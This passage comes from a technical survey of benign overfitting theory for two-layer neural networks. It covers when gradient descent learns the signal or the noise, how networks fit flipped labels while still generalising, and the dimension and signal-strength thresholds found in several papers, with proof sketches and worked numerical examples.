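A larger q magnifies the starting advantage further. For n = 1,000, the boundary moves as follows:

| q | n·SNR^q at SNR 0.2 | n·SNR^q at SNR 0.05 | SNR at which n·SNR^q = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40 | 2.5 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.006 | 0.18 |

The theorems of Cao and colleagues exclude q = 2. Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) analysed that case with the same decomposition in *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*. Growth is then exponential, and the starting values affect the learning times only logarithmically. The outcome depends mainly on the ratio of the signal and noise growth rates, which gives a boundary set by n·SNR². Their theorem on ordinary gradient descent covers the side where the network learns the noise faster than the signal. If the signal is weak enough, the theorem requires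 d to be of order n², which is far less than m⁴n⁴.

Huang and colleagues also trained such a network on artificial data, with n = 200, d = 2,000, ‖μ‖ = 2 and σ = 0.5. The noise coefficients grew far larger than the signal coefficients, and the network fitted the training data but predicted new data poorly, even though these settings give n·SNR² = 1.6, which looks slightly favourable to the signal. This close to the boundary, constants such as the factor of ½ in the calculation above decide the outcome. Only half of the examples push any one neuron along μ, so the signal's growth rate is only 0.8 times that of the noise.

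In a wider set of runs, with SNR between 0.03 and 0.10 and n between 100 and 700, ordinary gradient descent failed to generalise when the SNR was below the order of 1/√n. This is the boundary that the q = 2 calculation predicts.

The calculation does not carry over to the plain ReLU (q = 1), for which every active neuron learns at the same speed.

Several later papers compare the same two times in other settings. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (2025) studies a form of gradient descent that protects the privacy of training data. Its proof that ordinary gradient descent fits the noise assumes that 1/SNR is at least n^(1/q), up to logarithms, which is the same boundary rearranged. *Provable Effects of Data Replay in Continual Learning* (2026) compares the two times for networks trained on a sequence of tasks, and one of its conditions contains the cubes of the signal strengths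 and of the noise length. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) studies networks that learn from a teacher network to resist deliberately altered inputs. It proves that the largest noise coefficient grows at each step by at least a constant times its own square, as in the q = 3 case here, and examines when that coefficient first crosses a threshold.

### The two theorems

Cao and colleagues prove one theorem for each side of the boundary. Both assume clean labels, noise perpendicular to μ, and the following conditions, in which a tilde means that logarithmic factors are left out:

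- The dimension d is at least of order m^a·n^b, where a is the larger of 2 and 4/(q−2), and b is the larger of 4 and (2q−2)/(q−2).
- Both n and m are at least some power of log d.
- The learning rate η is at most Õ(1) divided by the larger of ‖μ‖² and σ²d.
- The starting scale σ₀ lies in a range that makes the starting inner products small, but large enough to exceed the errors caused by noise vectors that are not quite perpendicular.

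For any target training loss ε > 0, with probability at least 1 − 1/d, there is a step no later than the limit in the last row of the table at which all the statements in the relevant column hold.

| | Signal theorem | Noise theorem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Condition | n·SNR^q = Ω̃(1) | 1/(n·SNR^q) = Ω̃(1) |
| Signal coefficients | The largest γ in each half is Ω(1) | Every γ is Õ(σ₀‖μ‖) |
| Noise coefficients | Every ρ is Õ(σ₀σ√d) in size | For every example i, the largest ρᵢ is Ω(1) |
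| Training loss | At most ε | At most ε |
| Test loss | At most 6ε + exp(−n²) | At least 0.1 |
| Limit on the number of steps, up to constants and logarithms | m/(ησ₀^(q−2)‖μ‖^q) + m³/(ηε‖μ‖²) | nm/(ησ₀^(q−2)(σ√d)^q) + nm³/(ηεσ²d) |

We can tell which theorem applies from the coefficients but not from the training loss, which can be made as small as desired under either theorem. In the signal theorem, the noise coefficients stay at about the size of the inner products between the random starting weights and the noise. In the noise theorem, the signal coefficients stay at about the size of the starting weights' inner products with the signal.

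Neither theorem applies in a narrow band between the two conditions. The width of this band depends on the omitted logarithms, which include powers of log(1/ε), so the band widens slowly as the target training loss gets smaller.

The noise theorem gives a lower bound on test loss, not test error. Its proof shows that on at least half of new examples, both halves of the network have outputs of at most 1. The loss on each of these examples is at least log(1 + 1/e), or about 0.31, so the average loss is at least 0.15. But a network could have a loss of 0.31 on every new example and still classify them all correctly, with low confidence. The theorem therefore does not establish harmful overfitting in the sense of a high test error.

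The coefficient sizes suggest that the test error is still high. The weights' inner products with a new signal patch are of order σ₀‖μ‖, whereas those with a new noise patch are at least about σ₀σ√d, which is much larger when the SNR is small. The noise patch therefore largely determines the sign of the output, and it carries no information about the label. Huang and colleagues proved a corresponding result for q = 2, where the test error is at least 0.24 after ordinary gradient descent.

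### The two-stage proof

The exact update rules are difficult to analyse because they are all connected. Each gᵢ depends on the output for example i, and the output depends on the coefficients of all 2m neurons. Cao and colleagues deal with this by dividing training into two stages.

The first stage lasts until some coefficient reaches order one. Until then, every output is at most of order one, so every gᵢ lies between two positive constants. Replacing gᵢ by these constants separates the equations and makes the comparison of times rigorous.

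The proof of the signal theorem first uses induction to find a period in which no noise coefficient can exceed σ₀σ√d/2. If the bound has held so far, every step has been small, and adding up the largest possible steps shows that the bound still holds at the next one. The proof then shows that the leading signal coefficient in each half reaches 2 within half of that period, provided that n·SNR^q is large enough. This part replaces the accelerating growth of A with exponential growth at the starting rate, which underestimates the true speed but is easier to handle, and introduces one of the logarithms in the final condition. Another logarithm arises because the bound has to hold for the largest of about 2mn starting inner products between neurons and noise vectors.

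In the second stage the examples become well fitted and gᵢ no longer stays near a constant. The proof now compares the network with a target network W*, whose weights are the starting weights plus a large multiple of jμ in every neuron. This target fits the training data through the signal alone. The key inequality states that each step reduces the squared distance between the current weights and W* by at least

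η·[(2q−1)·L − ε],

where L is the current training loss. As long as L is above ε, the network moves closer to the target. A squared distance cannot fall below zero, so the loss cannot stay above ε indefinitely. The squared distance at the start of the stage is about m³/‖μ‖² up to logarithms, and dividing it by ηε gives the second term in the limit on the number of steps.

Such an argument normally requires a loss that is convex in the weights, so that every local minimum is a global minimum. A neural network's loss is not convex in its weights. However, multiplying every weight in this network by a positive number c multiplies its output by c^q. This property and the convexity of the logistic loss in the output are enough for the argument to hold once the leading signal coefficients are large. These coefficients stay large because γ cannot decrease.

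The noise coefficients don't catch up with the signal coefficients during the second stage. The distance argument also limits the sum of the training losses over all steps of that stage. Since gᵢ is never larger than the loss on example i, this limits how much further the noise coefficients for that example can grow. They stay below σ₀σ√d, twice the bound from the first stage.

The proof of the noise theorem swaps the roles of signal and noise. The leading noise coefficient of every example reaches 2 while the signal coefficients are still tiny. The target network for the second stage then adds the noise vectors of the training examples to the starting weights, with each neuron receiving those from the class that neuron supports.

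The bound on the test loss in the signal theorem follows from the patch structure. A new example has the same signal patch as every training example in its class, so only the noise patch can change the output. The new noise vector is independent of the weights, and its inner products with them are at most 1/2 except with very small probability. The outputs on the new example and on a well-fitted training example therefore differ by at most 1, which can multiply a small logistic loss by roughly e. The proof gives a factor of 2e, or about 5.4, which rounds up to 6. The rare exceptions contribute the term exp(−n²).

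### Clean labels leave nothing that has to be memorised

Cao and colleagues call the outcome of the signal theorem benign overfitting. The trained network fits every training label and predicts well, but it hardly uses the noise. For q = 3, the condition on σ₀ keeps σ₀σ√d below about 1/(m²n), ignoring logarithmic factors. With m = 10 and n = 1,000, that bound is 0.00001, and the activation cubes it. Deleting the noise patches from the training set would barely change the trained network.

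The result therefore does not resolve the puzzle about wrong labels because, as Frei and colleagues note, a network trained on these data has no noisy labels to overfit. With flipped labels, some noise coefficients would have to grow well beyond their starting size, and γ might no longer rise at every step.

The signal theorem shows that having enough capacity to memorise the data does not by itself make a network do so, which means capacity alone cannot explain poor generalisation. By the noise theorem, a network of this kind can fit the data through the noise. With the same architecture and training method, whether it does so depends on how many examples share the signal and how strong the signal is.

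In the noise theorem, the network memorises training examples unnecessarily, since the labels are clean and the signal alone would fit all of them. This memorisation leaves it with a poor test loss. Neither theorem describes a network that memorises individual training examples and still predicts new ones well.

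## Can a network fit wrong labels and still classify new data correctly?

In this model, a network can fit wrong labels and still classify new data correctly if the dimension is high enough, the signal is strong enough and few enough labels are wrong. One theorem proves this for two-layer networks in the additive model, and another proves it in the patch model. The trained network fits each flipped label through that example's own noise vector, yet its test error stays close to the flip probability p. The patch-model theorem also shows that the same training fails when the signal is too weak.

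### How a flipped label works against the signal

With clean labels, every training example pushes the network towards the signal. A flipped example pushes it away, because its signal patch is yμ while its recorded label ỹ is −y. In the patch model with ReLU neurons, one step of gradient descent changes a neuron's signal coefficient γ by

(η/nm)·‖μ‖²·[Σ gᵢφ′ over clean examples − Σ gᵢφ′ over flipped examples].

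Here φ′ is 1 if the neuron is active on the example's signal patch and 0 otherwise. The factor gᵢ again measures how much example i still influences training, now with ỹᵢ in place of yᵢ.

If every gᵢ were the same and p were 0.1, the clean examples would outweigh the flipped ones by nine to one. But if the network learns the signal first, the clean examples are well fitted and have small gᵢ, while the flipped examples are badly misclassified and have gᵢ close to 1. Once the average gᵢ of the flipped examples is more than nine times that of the clean ones, γ starts to fall, which a proof has to rule out.

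### Earlier results for linear classifiers

Chatterji and Long ruled it out for linear classifiers. They studied the maximum margin classifier, which is the shortest weight vector w with ỹᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every training example. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of this vector whenever some linear rule fits all the labels. For additive data with σ = 1, they proved that its test error is at most

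p + exp(−c·‖μ‖⁴/d)

for some positive constant c. They assumed that p is below a small constant, that ‖μ‖² is at least of order log n, and that d is at least a large constant times both n‖μ‖² and n² log n.

This bound does not improve with more training data, because n does not appear in the exponent. *Risk Bounds for Over-parameterized Maximum Margin Classification on Sub-Gaussian Mixtures* (Cao, Gu and Belkin, 2021) proved a stronger bound for clean labels, with an exponent of order n‖μ‖⁴/(n‖μ‖² + d), and matching lower bounds. When d is larger than n‖μ‖², the exponent is essentially n‖μ‖⁴/d. Wang and Thrampoulidis obtained the same exponent with flipped labels. They also needed d to be only of order n log n instead of n² log n, if d still exceeds a multiple of n‖μ‖².

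The factor n makes a large difference. For n = 50, d = 10,000 and ‖μ‖ = 8, ‖μ‖⁴/d is only 0.41, while n‖μ‖⁴/d is about 20. Chatterji and Long's bound lacks this factor because they bounded the length of w by adding up the lengths of all the examples' contributions, as if these pointed in the same direction. But the sum of n perpendicular unit vectors has length √n, not n. The exponent contains the square of the length, so replacing n with √n gains a factor of n.

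### The theorems for neural networks

Frei and colleagues used the sharper bound on length when they extended the argument to two-layer networks on additive data. Their activation is a smoothed leaky ReLU, which is close to z for positive z and to a small multiple of z for negative z, with a smooth curve joining the two. Its slope is never zero, so every example always affects every neuron. Kou and colleagues proved a similar theorem for the ordinary ReLU on patch data.

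| | Additive model, smoothed leaky ReLU | Patch model, ReLU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip probability p | Below a small constant | Below a small constant |
| Signal ‖μ‖² | At least of order σ² log n | At least of order σ² log n |
| Dimension d | At least of order n‖μ‖²/σ² and n² log n | The same, with extra logarithms |
| Width m | Any | At least of order log n |
| Steps to reach training loss ε | Of order 1/ε² | Of order 1/ε, up to logarithms |
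| Test error, upper bound | p + 2exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(Cσ⁴d)) | p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ⁴d)) if n‖μ‖⁴ ≥ C₁σ⁴d |
| Test error, lower bound | None given | p + 0.1 if n‖μ‖⁴ ≤ C₃σ⁴d |

Neither paper gives the values of the constants C, C₁, C₂ and C₃. The table omits the dependence on the failure probability, which can be made small. The ReLU theorem gives no bound on the test error when n‖μ‖⁴ is between C₃σ⁴d and C₁σ⁴d.

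Any training loss below 1/(2n) guarantees that the network fits every training label, because the total loss over all n examples is then less than 1/2, and a single misclassified example would contribute at least log 2, or about 0.69. Neither result depends on stopping training early. Frei and colleagues allow training to continue for any length of time, and Kou and colleagues allow any number of steps up to a polynomial in the other quantities.

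The dimension d no longer has to grow with a power of the width, as it did in the clean-label theorems of Cao, Chen and colleagues. Other conditions are still far from ordinary practice. Frei and colleagues require a learning rate of at most order 1/d², which is about one hundred-millionth for d = 10,000. Kou and colleagues allow a larger rate, of order d^(−3/2).

### Why the loss falls at about the same rate on every example

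Both proofs rely on an idea from Chatterji and Long. Suppose the training inputs are exactly perpendicular and equally long. For a linear classifier, each gradient step adds some multiple of every labelled input ỹᵢxᵢ to w. Because the inputs are perpendicular, one example's contribution doesn't affect the output for any other. All the examples start with the same loss and follow the same update rule, so their losses stay equal throughout training. Flipping a label doesn't change this, because a reversed vector is still perpendicular to the rest.

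Inputs in the additive model are only nearly perpendicular. The inner product of two inputs is at most about ‖μ‖² + σ²√d, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the squared length of each is about σ²d. In the worst case, the other examples together disturb the fitting of example i by about n‖μ‖² + nσ²√d. This is small compared with σ²d if d is much larger than both n‖μ‖²/σ² and n², hence the two conditions on the dimension.

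The loss function keeps small disturbances from adding up over many steps. Suppose the loss on one example is several times that on another. The first example then has a larger gradient, so its loss falls faster and the ratio of the two losses shrinks. Chatterji and Long use this in a proof by induction for the exponential loss. If the ratio is below a certain constant, one short step can't take it above twice that constant, and if it is already above the constant, the next step doesn't increase it. The ratio therefore never exceeds twice the constant.

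For a neural network, Frei and colleagues apply the same argument to each example's gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The gradients of two examples overlap no more than their inputs do, and the leaky slope keeps each gradient's squared length at order d.

This proof does not work for the ReLU, whose slope is 0 for negative inputs and jumps to 1 for positive ones. Kou and colleagues instead use the signal-noise decomposition. They show that the margin ỹᵢ·f(xᵢ) is close to the average of example i's noise coefficients over the neurons that support its recorded label. They then prove that the averages for any two examples differ by at most a constant, using the same two cases as Chatterji and Long.

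If the ratio between any two gᵢ is at most K, no example has more than K times the influence of any other. The flipped examples, which make up a fraction p of the data, can then outweigh the clean ones only if pK is greater than 1 − p. This never happens when p is small enough, so γ rises at every step.

Kou and colleagues checked the balance in a training run with n = 20, d = 100, ‖μ‖ = 5, σ = 1 and p = 0.1. The largest and smallest margins never differed by more than 6, the training loss approached zero, and the test error reached 0.1, the lowest possible. A gap of 6 allows influences to differ by a factor of up to e⁶, or about 400. If every flipped example had the largest influence and every clean one the smallest, training could tolerate only about one wrong label in 400. Training succeeded with p = 0.1, so the worst-case argument probably greatly underestimates how large p can be. The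 run also falls outside the theorem's conditions, which require d to exceed both n‖μ‖² = 500 and n² = 400.

*Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2025) applies the same induction to data in which classes can differ in their noise and signal strength. The allowed ratio then has to grow with the differences between the classes.

### Deriving the threshold

With roughly equal losses, a short calculation shows why n‖μ‖⁴ and σ⁴d are the quantities to compare. The slope of an active ReLU neuron is always 1, so its coefficients do not speed up as they grow. Let g be the common value of the gᵢ. At each step,

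- the noise coefficient ρ of one example grows by about (η/nm)·σ²d·g,
- the signal coefficient γ grows by about (η/nm)·‖μ‖²·n·g.

The second line ignores a constant factor, because only about half of the examples activate the neuron through their signal patches and the flipped ones count negatively. Dividing gives

γ/ρ ≈ n‖μ‖²/(σ²d) = n·SNR².

The common factor g cancels, so the ratio stays the same throughout training. Kou and colleagues prove this up to constants. An important step is showing that once a neuron is active on the noise of an example whose label the neuron supports, it stays active on that noise for the rest of training.

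With the steeper activation used by Cao, Chen and colleagues, the network learned almost only the signal or almost only the noise. Here it learns both together, which is necessary for learning the class while also fitting the wrongly labelled points.

In units where each ρ is 1, a training example's own noise contributes 1 in favour of its recorded label, and the signal contributes n·SNR² in favour of its true label. The network therefore fits a flipped example if n·SNR² is less than 1.

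On a new example, the n noise vectors stored in the weights together contribute only about √(n/d), because of near-orthogonality. The signal is larger than this if

n‖μ‖²/(σ²d) > √(n/d), or equivalently n‖μ‖⁴ > σ⁴d.

Both conditions hold when ‖μ‖ is between σ(d/n)^(1/4) and σ(d/n)^(1/2). The larger d is compared with n, the wider this range becomes.

### A worked example

With n = 50, d = 10,000 and σ = 1, the range runs from about 3.8 to 14.1. A signal of length 8 is inside this range, and one of length 2 is below it.

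| | ‖μ‖ = 8 | ‖μ‖ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contribution of the signal | 0.32 | 0.02 |
| Contribution of a training example's own noise | 1 | 1 |
| Typical contribution of stored noise on a new example | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| n‖μ‖⁴, to compare with σ⁴d = 10,000 | 204,800 | 800 |

With ‖μ‖ = 8, a training example with a flipped label gets a contribution towards that label of 1 from its own noise and −0.32 from the signal. The total is positive, at 0.68, so the network fits the flipped label. On a new example, the signal contributes 0.32 towards the true label, more than four times the typical contribution of the stored noise, so the network nearly always predicts the true label.

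With ‖μ‖ = 2, the network fits flipped examples even more easily, but on a new example the stored noise typically contributes more than three times as much as the signal. If that noise contribution is Gaussian, the network gets the true label wrong about 39% of the time.

This is only an order-of-magnitude sketch, because it sets every constant to 1 while the theorems require large constants. In particular, d = 10,000 is barely above n² log n, which is about 9,800.

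In the additive model, a linear classifier can make few errors even when its weights are quite inaccurate. With the same numbers and ‖μ‖ = 8, the part of w along the signal has length 0.32/8 = 0.04, and the part from stored noise has length √50/100, or about 0.07. The angle between w and μ is therefore about 60 degrees, but the error on true labels is still Q(8·cos 60°) = Q(4), or about 0.003%. Chatterji and Long compare this to a vote among 100 independent experts, each of whom is right three times out of four. Even if someone reverses 25 of the votes, the majority is still right more than 95% of the time.

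### Why the network fails below the threshold

Kou and colleagues prove the lower bound of p + 0.1 by showing that the stored noise often outweighs the signal on a new example.

Let G(ξ) be the contribution of a new noise vector ξ, and let S be the size that |G(ξ)| has to reach to outweigh the signal. Because the noise is independent of the true label, the network is wrong at least half the time when |G(ξ)| is at least S.

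The proof finds a fixed vector v, no longer than 0.06σ, such that for every ξ

[G(ξ + v) − G(ξ)] + [G(−ξ + v) − G(−ξ)] ≥ 4S.

If all four values of G were smaller than S in size, the left side would be less than 4S, so at least one value has size S or more. The probabilities that each value is that large therefore add up to at least 1. These four probabilities are nearly equal, because ξ and −ξ have the same distribution and adding such a short v changes the probability of any event by at most 0.03. Each is therefore at least 0.22.

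The network therefore gets the true label wrong at least 11% of the time. The test error is then at least p + (1 − 2p)·0.11, which is above p + 0.1 if p is less than about 0.045. This bound on the test error shows directly that the overfitting is harmful, whereas the clean-label theorem of Cao, Chen and colleagues bounded only the test loss.

Chatterji and Long found a similar boundary for linear classifiers in simulations. With n = 100 and 10% of the labels flipped, they increased d from 100 to 3,000. Each input entry was +1 or −1, and s of the entries each matched the true label with probability 0.6, so ‖μ‖² = 0.04s and n‖μ‖⁴ = 0.16s². When s grew in proportion to √d, the ratio of n‖μ‖⁴ to d stayed constant, and so did the test error. When s grew slightly faster, in proportion to d^0.55 or d^0.65, the test error approached the Bayes error. The classifier fitted every training label in all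 runs.

### Could another method do better?

Frei and colleagues call their test error minimax optimal. The minimax error is the lowest error that any learning method can guarantee for every signal of a given length, when it has to learn the signal's direction from n examples. For additive data with Gaussian noise, σ = 1 and clean labels, they take a lower bound from Giraud and Verzelen's *Partial recovery bounds for clustering with the relaxed K-means* (2018). No method can guarantee an error below

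c·exp(−c′·min(‖μ‖², n‖μ‖⁴/d)),

where c and c′ are positive constants. Random label flips add p to the bound. Frei and colleagues assume that d is larger than n‖μ‖², which makes n‖μ‖⁴/d the smaller of the two terms. Their upper bound therefore has the same form as the lower bound.

In the additive model, when n‖μ‖⁴ is far below d, the data contain too little information for any method to find an arbitrary signal direction reliably, so interpolation is not the cause of the failure below the threshold.

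However, the constants in the exponents differ, and this can change the error greatly. For example, exp(−20) is about two in a billion, but dividing the exponent by 10 gives exp(−2), which is about 14%. Minimax optimality in this sense describes how the error changes with n, d and ‖μ‖. It doesn't guarantee that the network's error is close to the best possible on a particular dataset.

It also doesn't show that interpolation helps. In *Minimax Supervised Clustering in the Anisotropic Gaussian Mixture Model* (2021), Minsker, Ndaoud and Shen proved that averaging the labelled inputs is minimax optimal for clean labels too. Wang and Thrampoulidis found that averaging does better than the shortest interpolating vector when labels are clean and the noise is similar in all directions. Interpolation did better in some cases where one direction was much noisier than the rest.

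Averaging and interpolation are hard to tell apart in the setting of these theorems. If w is the sum of all the labelled inputs in the example with ‖μ‖ = 8 and p = 0.1, a flipped training example's own squared length contributes about 10,000 towards its recorded label. The signal in the other examples contributes about −2,600, and their noise typically adds or subtracts about 700. The sum therefore fits the flipped labels, even though it was not chosen to do so. Gradient descent on a linear classifier stays close to this sum because the losses are nearly equal, so each step adds nearly equal multiples of all the labelled inputs.

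In the patch model, comparing inputs patch by patch reveals the signal however weak it is, so the minimax argument does not apply. The majority of the labels then determines the signal's sign. With enough examples to make that majority reliable, this method would have a test error of p. The lower bound of p + 0.1 is therefore due to a weakness of this network and its training, not a lack of information in the data.

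### A stronger signal does not remove the cost of wrong labels

Hashimoto and colleagues analysed linear classifiers with the very strong signals that the network theorems exclude. With σ = 1, their bound on the test error in excess of p is proportional to

[p·n/d + 1/‖μ‖² + d/(n‖μ‖⁴)] / (1 − 2p)².

The last term reflects the threshold derived above. For Gaussian noise and d at least of order n², they proved that the excess error tends to zero exactly when the last term does. The middle term reflects the overlap between the two classes. The term p·n/d comes from fitting flipped labels and does not depend on the signal's strength.

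To see where this cost comes from, suppose that the noise vectors are exactly perpendicular to one another and to μ, and consider the shortest w that gives every training example a margin of exactly 1. If the signal contributes γ to a clean example, it contributes −γ to a flipped one. Their own noise must then supply 1 − γ and 1 + γ respectively. Minimising the length of w gives

γ = (1 − 2p)·n·SNR²/(1 + n·SNR²).

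As the signal gets stronger, γ approaches 1 − 2p. For p = 0.1, this limit is 0.8, so each clean example still needs 0.2 from its own noise and each flipped example needs 1.8. This stored noise contributes about 0.6·√(n/d) on a new example, so the ratio of noise to signal levels off at about 0.75·√(n/d), however long μ is. With clean labels, γ approaches 1 and the stored noise approaches zero.

Hashimoto and colleagues explain this geometrically. Multiplying each input by its recorded label moves the clean examples to a cloud around μ and the flipped ones to a cloud around −μ. A classifier that fits every label must have both clouds on the same side of its boundary. The further apart the clouds are, the further w has to turn away from μ.

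For n = 50 and d = 10,000, the limiting ratio is only about 0.05, which barely affects accuracy when the noise is Gaussian. The ratio would matter more if d were only a few times larger than n, but near-orthogonality is also a poor approximation in that case.

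## How do the loss, the dimension and the shape of the classes change the result?

The logistic-loss theorems on flipped labels assume that d exceeds n² and that a linear rule can separate the classes. With a loss that reaches exactly zero, a ReLU network can classify new data well and leave the flipped labels unfitted. A leaky ReLU network can fit flipped labels and still make few errors on new data when d is only a large multiple of n. In one dimension, however, fitting wrong labels does lasting harm to accuracy on new data. The threshold in the patch model stays the same when no linear rule separates the classes. In the additive model, a network can fit every label in such data before it learns anything that helps it classify new examples.

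### A loss that reaches exactly zero

The hinge loss on one example is max(0, 1 − ỹ·f(x)). While ỹ·f(x) is below 1, the example pushes the weights with constant strength. Once ỹ·f(x) reaches 1, the push stops completely, whereas under the logistic loss it only becomes weaker. George and colleagues used the hinge loss to train ReLU networks on additive data with perpendicular noise. They proved that training can end in three ways, depending on the strength of the signal:

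- If SNR² is at most of order 1/√(nd), the network fits every label but gets at least 1/8 of new examples wrong.
- If SNR² is between the orders of √((log n)/d) and 1/n, the network fits every label, and its error on new examples is at most exp(−c·d·SNR⁴) for some positive constant c.
- If SNR² is between the orders of 1/n and 1/(pn), the network fits only the clean labels, and the same bound on the error holds.

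For example, with n = 100, d = 1,000,000, p = 0.1 and every constant set to 1, overfitting is harmful for SNR² below 0.0001 and benign between about 0.002 and 0.01. Between 0.01 and 0.1, the flipped labels remain unfitted. None of the three theorems covers the range from 0.0001 to 0.002.

The boundary at 1/n is where one example's effect on a neuron roughly equals the combined opposing effect of the others. Take a flipped example with true label +1 and recorded label −1, and scale all inputs to length 1. To fit this example, the network needs at least one neuron that supports class −1 and is active on it. At each step, the flipped example raises its inner product with such a neuron by the learning rate η. Each clean example that activates the neuron lowers the same inner product by about η·SNR², because clean examples move the neuron along −μ. If n·SNR² is small, the flipped example's effect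 is larger and the network eventually fits the label. If n·SNR² is large, the neurons that support class −1 become inactive on the example, so the network cannot fit the label.

Only neurons that support class +1 are then active on the example, and its gradient updates change their weights until they are inactive on it too. The network's output on the example is now exactly zero, so the hinge loss is 1. Every ReLU has zero slope on this example, so it no longer affects training. The clean examples have reached zero loss and no longer contribute a gradient either, so all the weights stop changing.

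With the logistic loss, the weights could not stay in this state, because the clean examples would continue to push the neurons that support class +1 along μ, making those neurons active on the flipped example again. The logistic-loss theorems assume that n·SNR² is small, so they leave open whether a ReLU network would eventually fit the flipped labels at such signal strengths.

The upper limit of 1/(pn) keeps the flipped examples from undoing what the network has learned. There are pn of these examples, and each pushes neurons away from the signal as well as from itself. George and colleagues conjecture that this limit is stricter than necessary.

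The hinge loss also required a different kind of proof. The logistic-loss proofs bound the ratio between the influences of any two examples, but with the hinge loss this ratio is infinite when one example has zero loss and another does not. George and colleagues instead count how many times clean and flipped examples update each neuron. In the benign case, the clean examples quickly reach near-zero loss and then update the network only occasionally. This leaves enough neurons active on each flipped example for the network to fit it.

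The figure of 1/8 comes from comparing a new input x with its mirror image −x, which has the opposite true label and is equally likely. Because φ(z) − φ(−z) = z for the ReLU, the difference f(x) − f(−x) is a linear function of x. If that difference has the wrong sign, the network misclassifies at least one of the two inputs. When the signal is weak, stored noise gives the difference the wrong sign with probability at least 1/4, so the error is at least 1/8. If test labels are also flipped with probability p = 0.1, the measured test error is at least 20%.

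### Reducing the dimension from n² to n

Proofs based on near-orthogonality require the dimension to exceed n² because they allow for a worst case in which all of an example's inner products with the others have the same sign. The total size of these inner products must then stay below the example's squared length. The extra factor of log n allows for the largest inner product among all the pairs.

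The condition fails in lower dimensions. It requires the absolute cosines between one noise vector and all the others to add up to less than 1. With n = 1,000 and d = 4,000, these cosines average about 0.013 in absolute value, so 999 of them add up to about 12.6.

Karhadkar and colleagues replaced this condition with one on the singular values of the matrix of noise vectors, which bound the length of any combination c₁ξ₁ + … + cₙξₙ. If d is a large enough multiple of n, this length is always between two constant multiples of σ√d·‖c‖. For Gaussian noise in high dimension, the constants are close to 1 − √(n/d) and 1 + √(n/d), or 0.5 and 1.5 when d = 4n. These bounds are enough to estimate how large the weights' norm must be to fit the labels using the noise, even if the noise vectors overlap considerably.

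The other ingredient is approximate margin maximisation. Let w* be the maximum margin classifier, the shortest vector w with ỹᵢ⟨w, xᵢ⟩ ≥ 1 for every training example. A training method approximately maximises the margin if the network it produces satisfies ỹᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example and the total length of the network's weights is at most a fixed multiple of ‖w*‖.

Karhadkar and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the hinge loss has this property for leaky ReLU networks, with φ(z) = max(z, αz) for some α between 0 and 1. Their proof resembles the classical one for the perceptron, an early linear classifier. Suppose each output weight is +1 or −1. They compare the full set of trained weights, W, with a reference network W* in which each neuron has weights w* if its output weight is +1 and −w* if it is −1. Let U count the pushes during training, one for each example with ỹᵢ·f(xᵢ)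 < 1 at each step.

- Each push raises ⟨W, W*⟩ by at least ηαm, because w* fits every example and the slope of φ is never below α.
- Each push raises ‖W‖² by at most a constant times η, because the example has not yet reached the required margin and the steps are short.

The inner product ⟨W, W*⟩ cannot exceed ‖W‖·√m·‖w*‖. If the starting weights are small enough to ignore, ηαmU is therefore at most a constant times √(ηU)·√m·‖w*‖. It follows that

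ηU ≤ C‖w*‖²/(α²m) and ‖W‖ ≤ C‖w*‖/(α√m)

for some constant C. The number of pushes is finite, so the network fits every label whenever some linear rule can do so. This holds even at signal strengths where a ReLU network would leave the flipped labels unfitted.

Limiting the length of the weights forces the network to use the signal when it is strong. With inputs scaled to length 1, fitting all n labels through the noise takes weights with squared length of order n. Fitting the clean labels through the signal and only the flipped ones through the noise takes a squared length of about 1/SNR² + pn. If SNR² is at least of order 1/(pn) and p is small, the second is much smaller. A network whose weights are nearly as short as possible therefore cannot fit all the clean labels through the noise.

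For d at least a large multiple of n, p at most a small multiple of α², and SNR² at least of order 1/(pn), Karhadkar and colleagues prove that the error on true labels is at most

exp(−cα²·d/(pn)).

They also prove that the error is at least exp(−C·d/(αpn)) if enough labels are wrong. With d/n and p fixed, the error therefore stays above some positive constant however large n becomes. The constant may be tiny, but the overfitting is benign in the strict sense only if d/(pn) grows without limit. Linear classifiers with very strong signals have the same remaining error from fitting wrong labels.

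The condition on SNR² becomes stricter as p falls, which is odd, because fewer wrong labels should not make the problem harder. This dependence on p is probably a by-product of comparing 1/SNR² with pn.

Overfitting is harmful, with an error of at least 1/8, if SNR² is at most of order α³/d. For fixed α, the weights in this range correspond to a linear rule of length about √n. On a new example, the signal contributes at most about √n·SNR and the stored noise contributes about √(n/d). The noise contribution is larger when SNR² is below 1/d, which means the signal μ is shorter than σ.

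### What the logistic loss converges to

For linear classifiers, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of w*. The corresponding problem for a network is to minimise ‖W‖² subject to ỹᵢ·f(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every example. Theorems by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky apply to ReLU and leaky ReLU networks without bias terms, in which doubling the trained weights doubles the output. They show that once the training loss is low enough, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely short steps) converges in direction to a point that satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for this problem. These conditions are necessary for a minimum but not sufficient.

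Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Classifiers and Leaky ReLU Networks from KKT Conditions*, showed what such a point looks like for a leaky ReLU network on nearly orthogonal data. Let aⱼ be the fixed output weight of neuron j, which is positive for half of the neurons and negative for the other half, always with the same size. The KKT conditions give

wⱼ = aⱼ·Σᵢ λᵢỹᵢφ′(⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩)·xᵢ

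with nonnegative numbers λᵢ. Near-orthogonality makes example i's own term the largest part of ⟨wⱼ, xᵢ⟩, so this inner product has the same sign as aⱼỹᵢ. A neuron with a positive output weight therefore has slope 1 on examples with recorded label +1 and slope α on the rest.

Let u₊ be the sum of λᵢxᵢ over examples with recorded label +1, and u₋ the same sum for label −1. All positive neurons then point along u₊ − αu₋ and all negative neurons along u₋ − αu₊. The output has the sign of

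φ(⟨u₊ − αu₋, x⟩) − φ(⟨u₋ − αu₊, x⟩).

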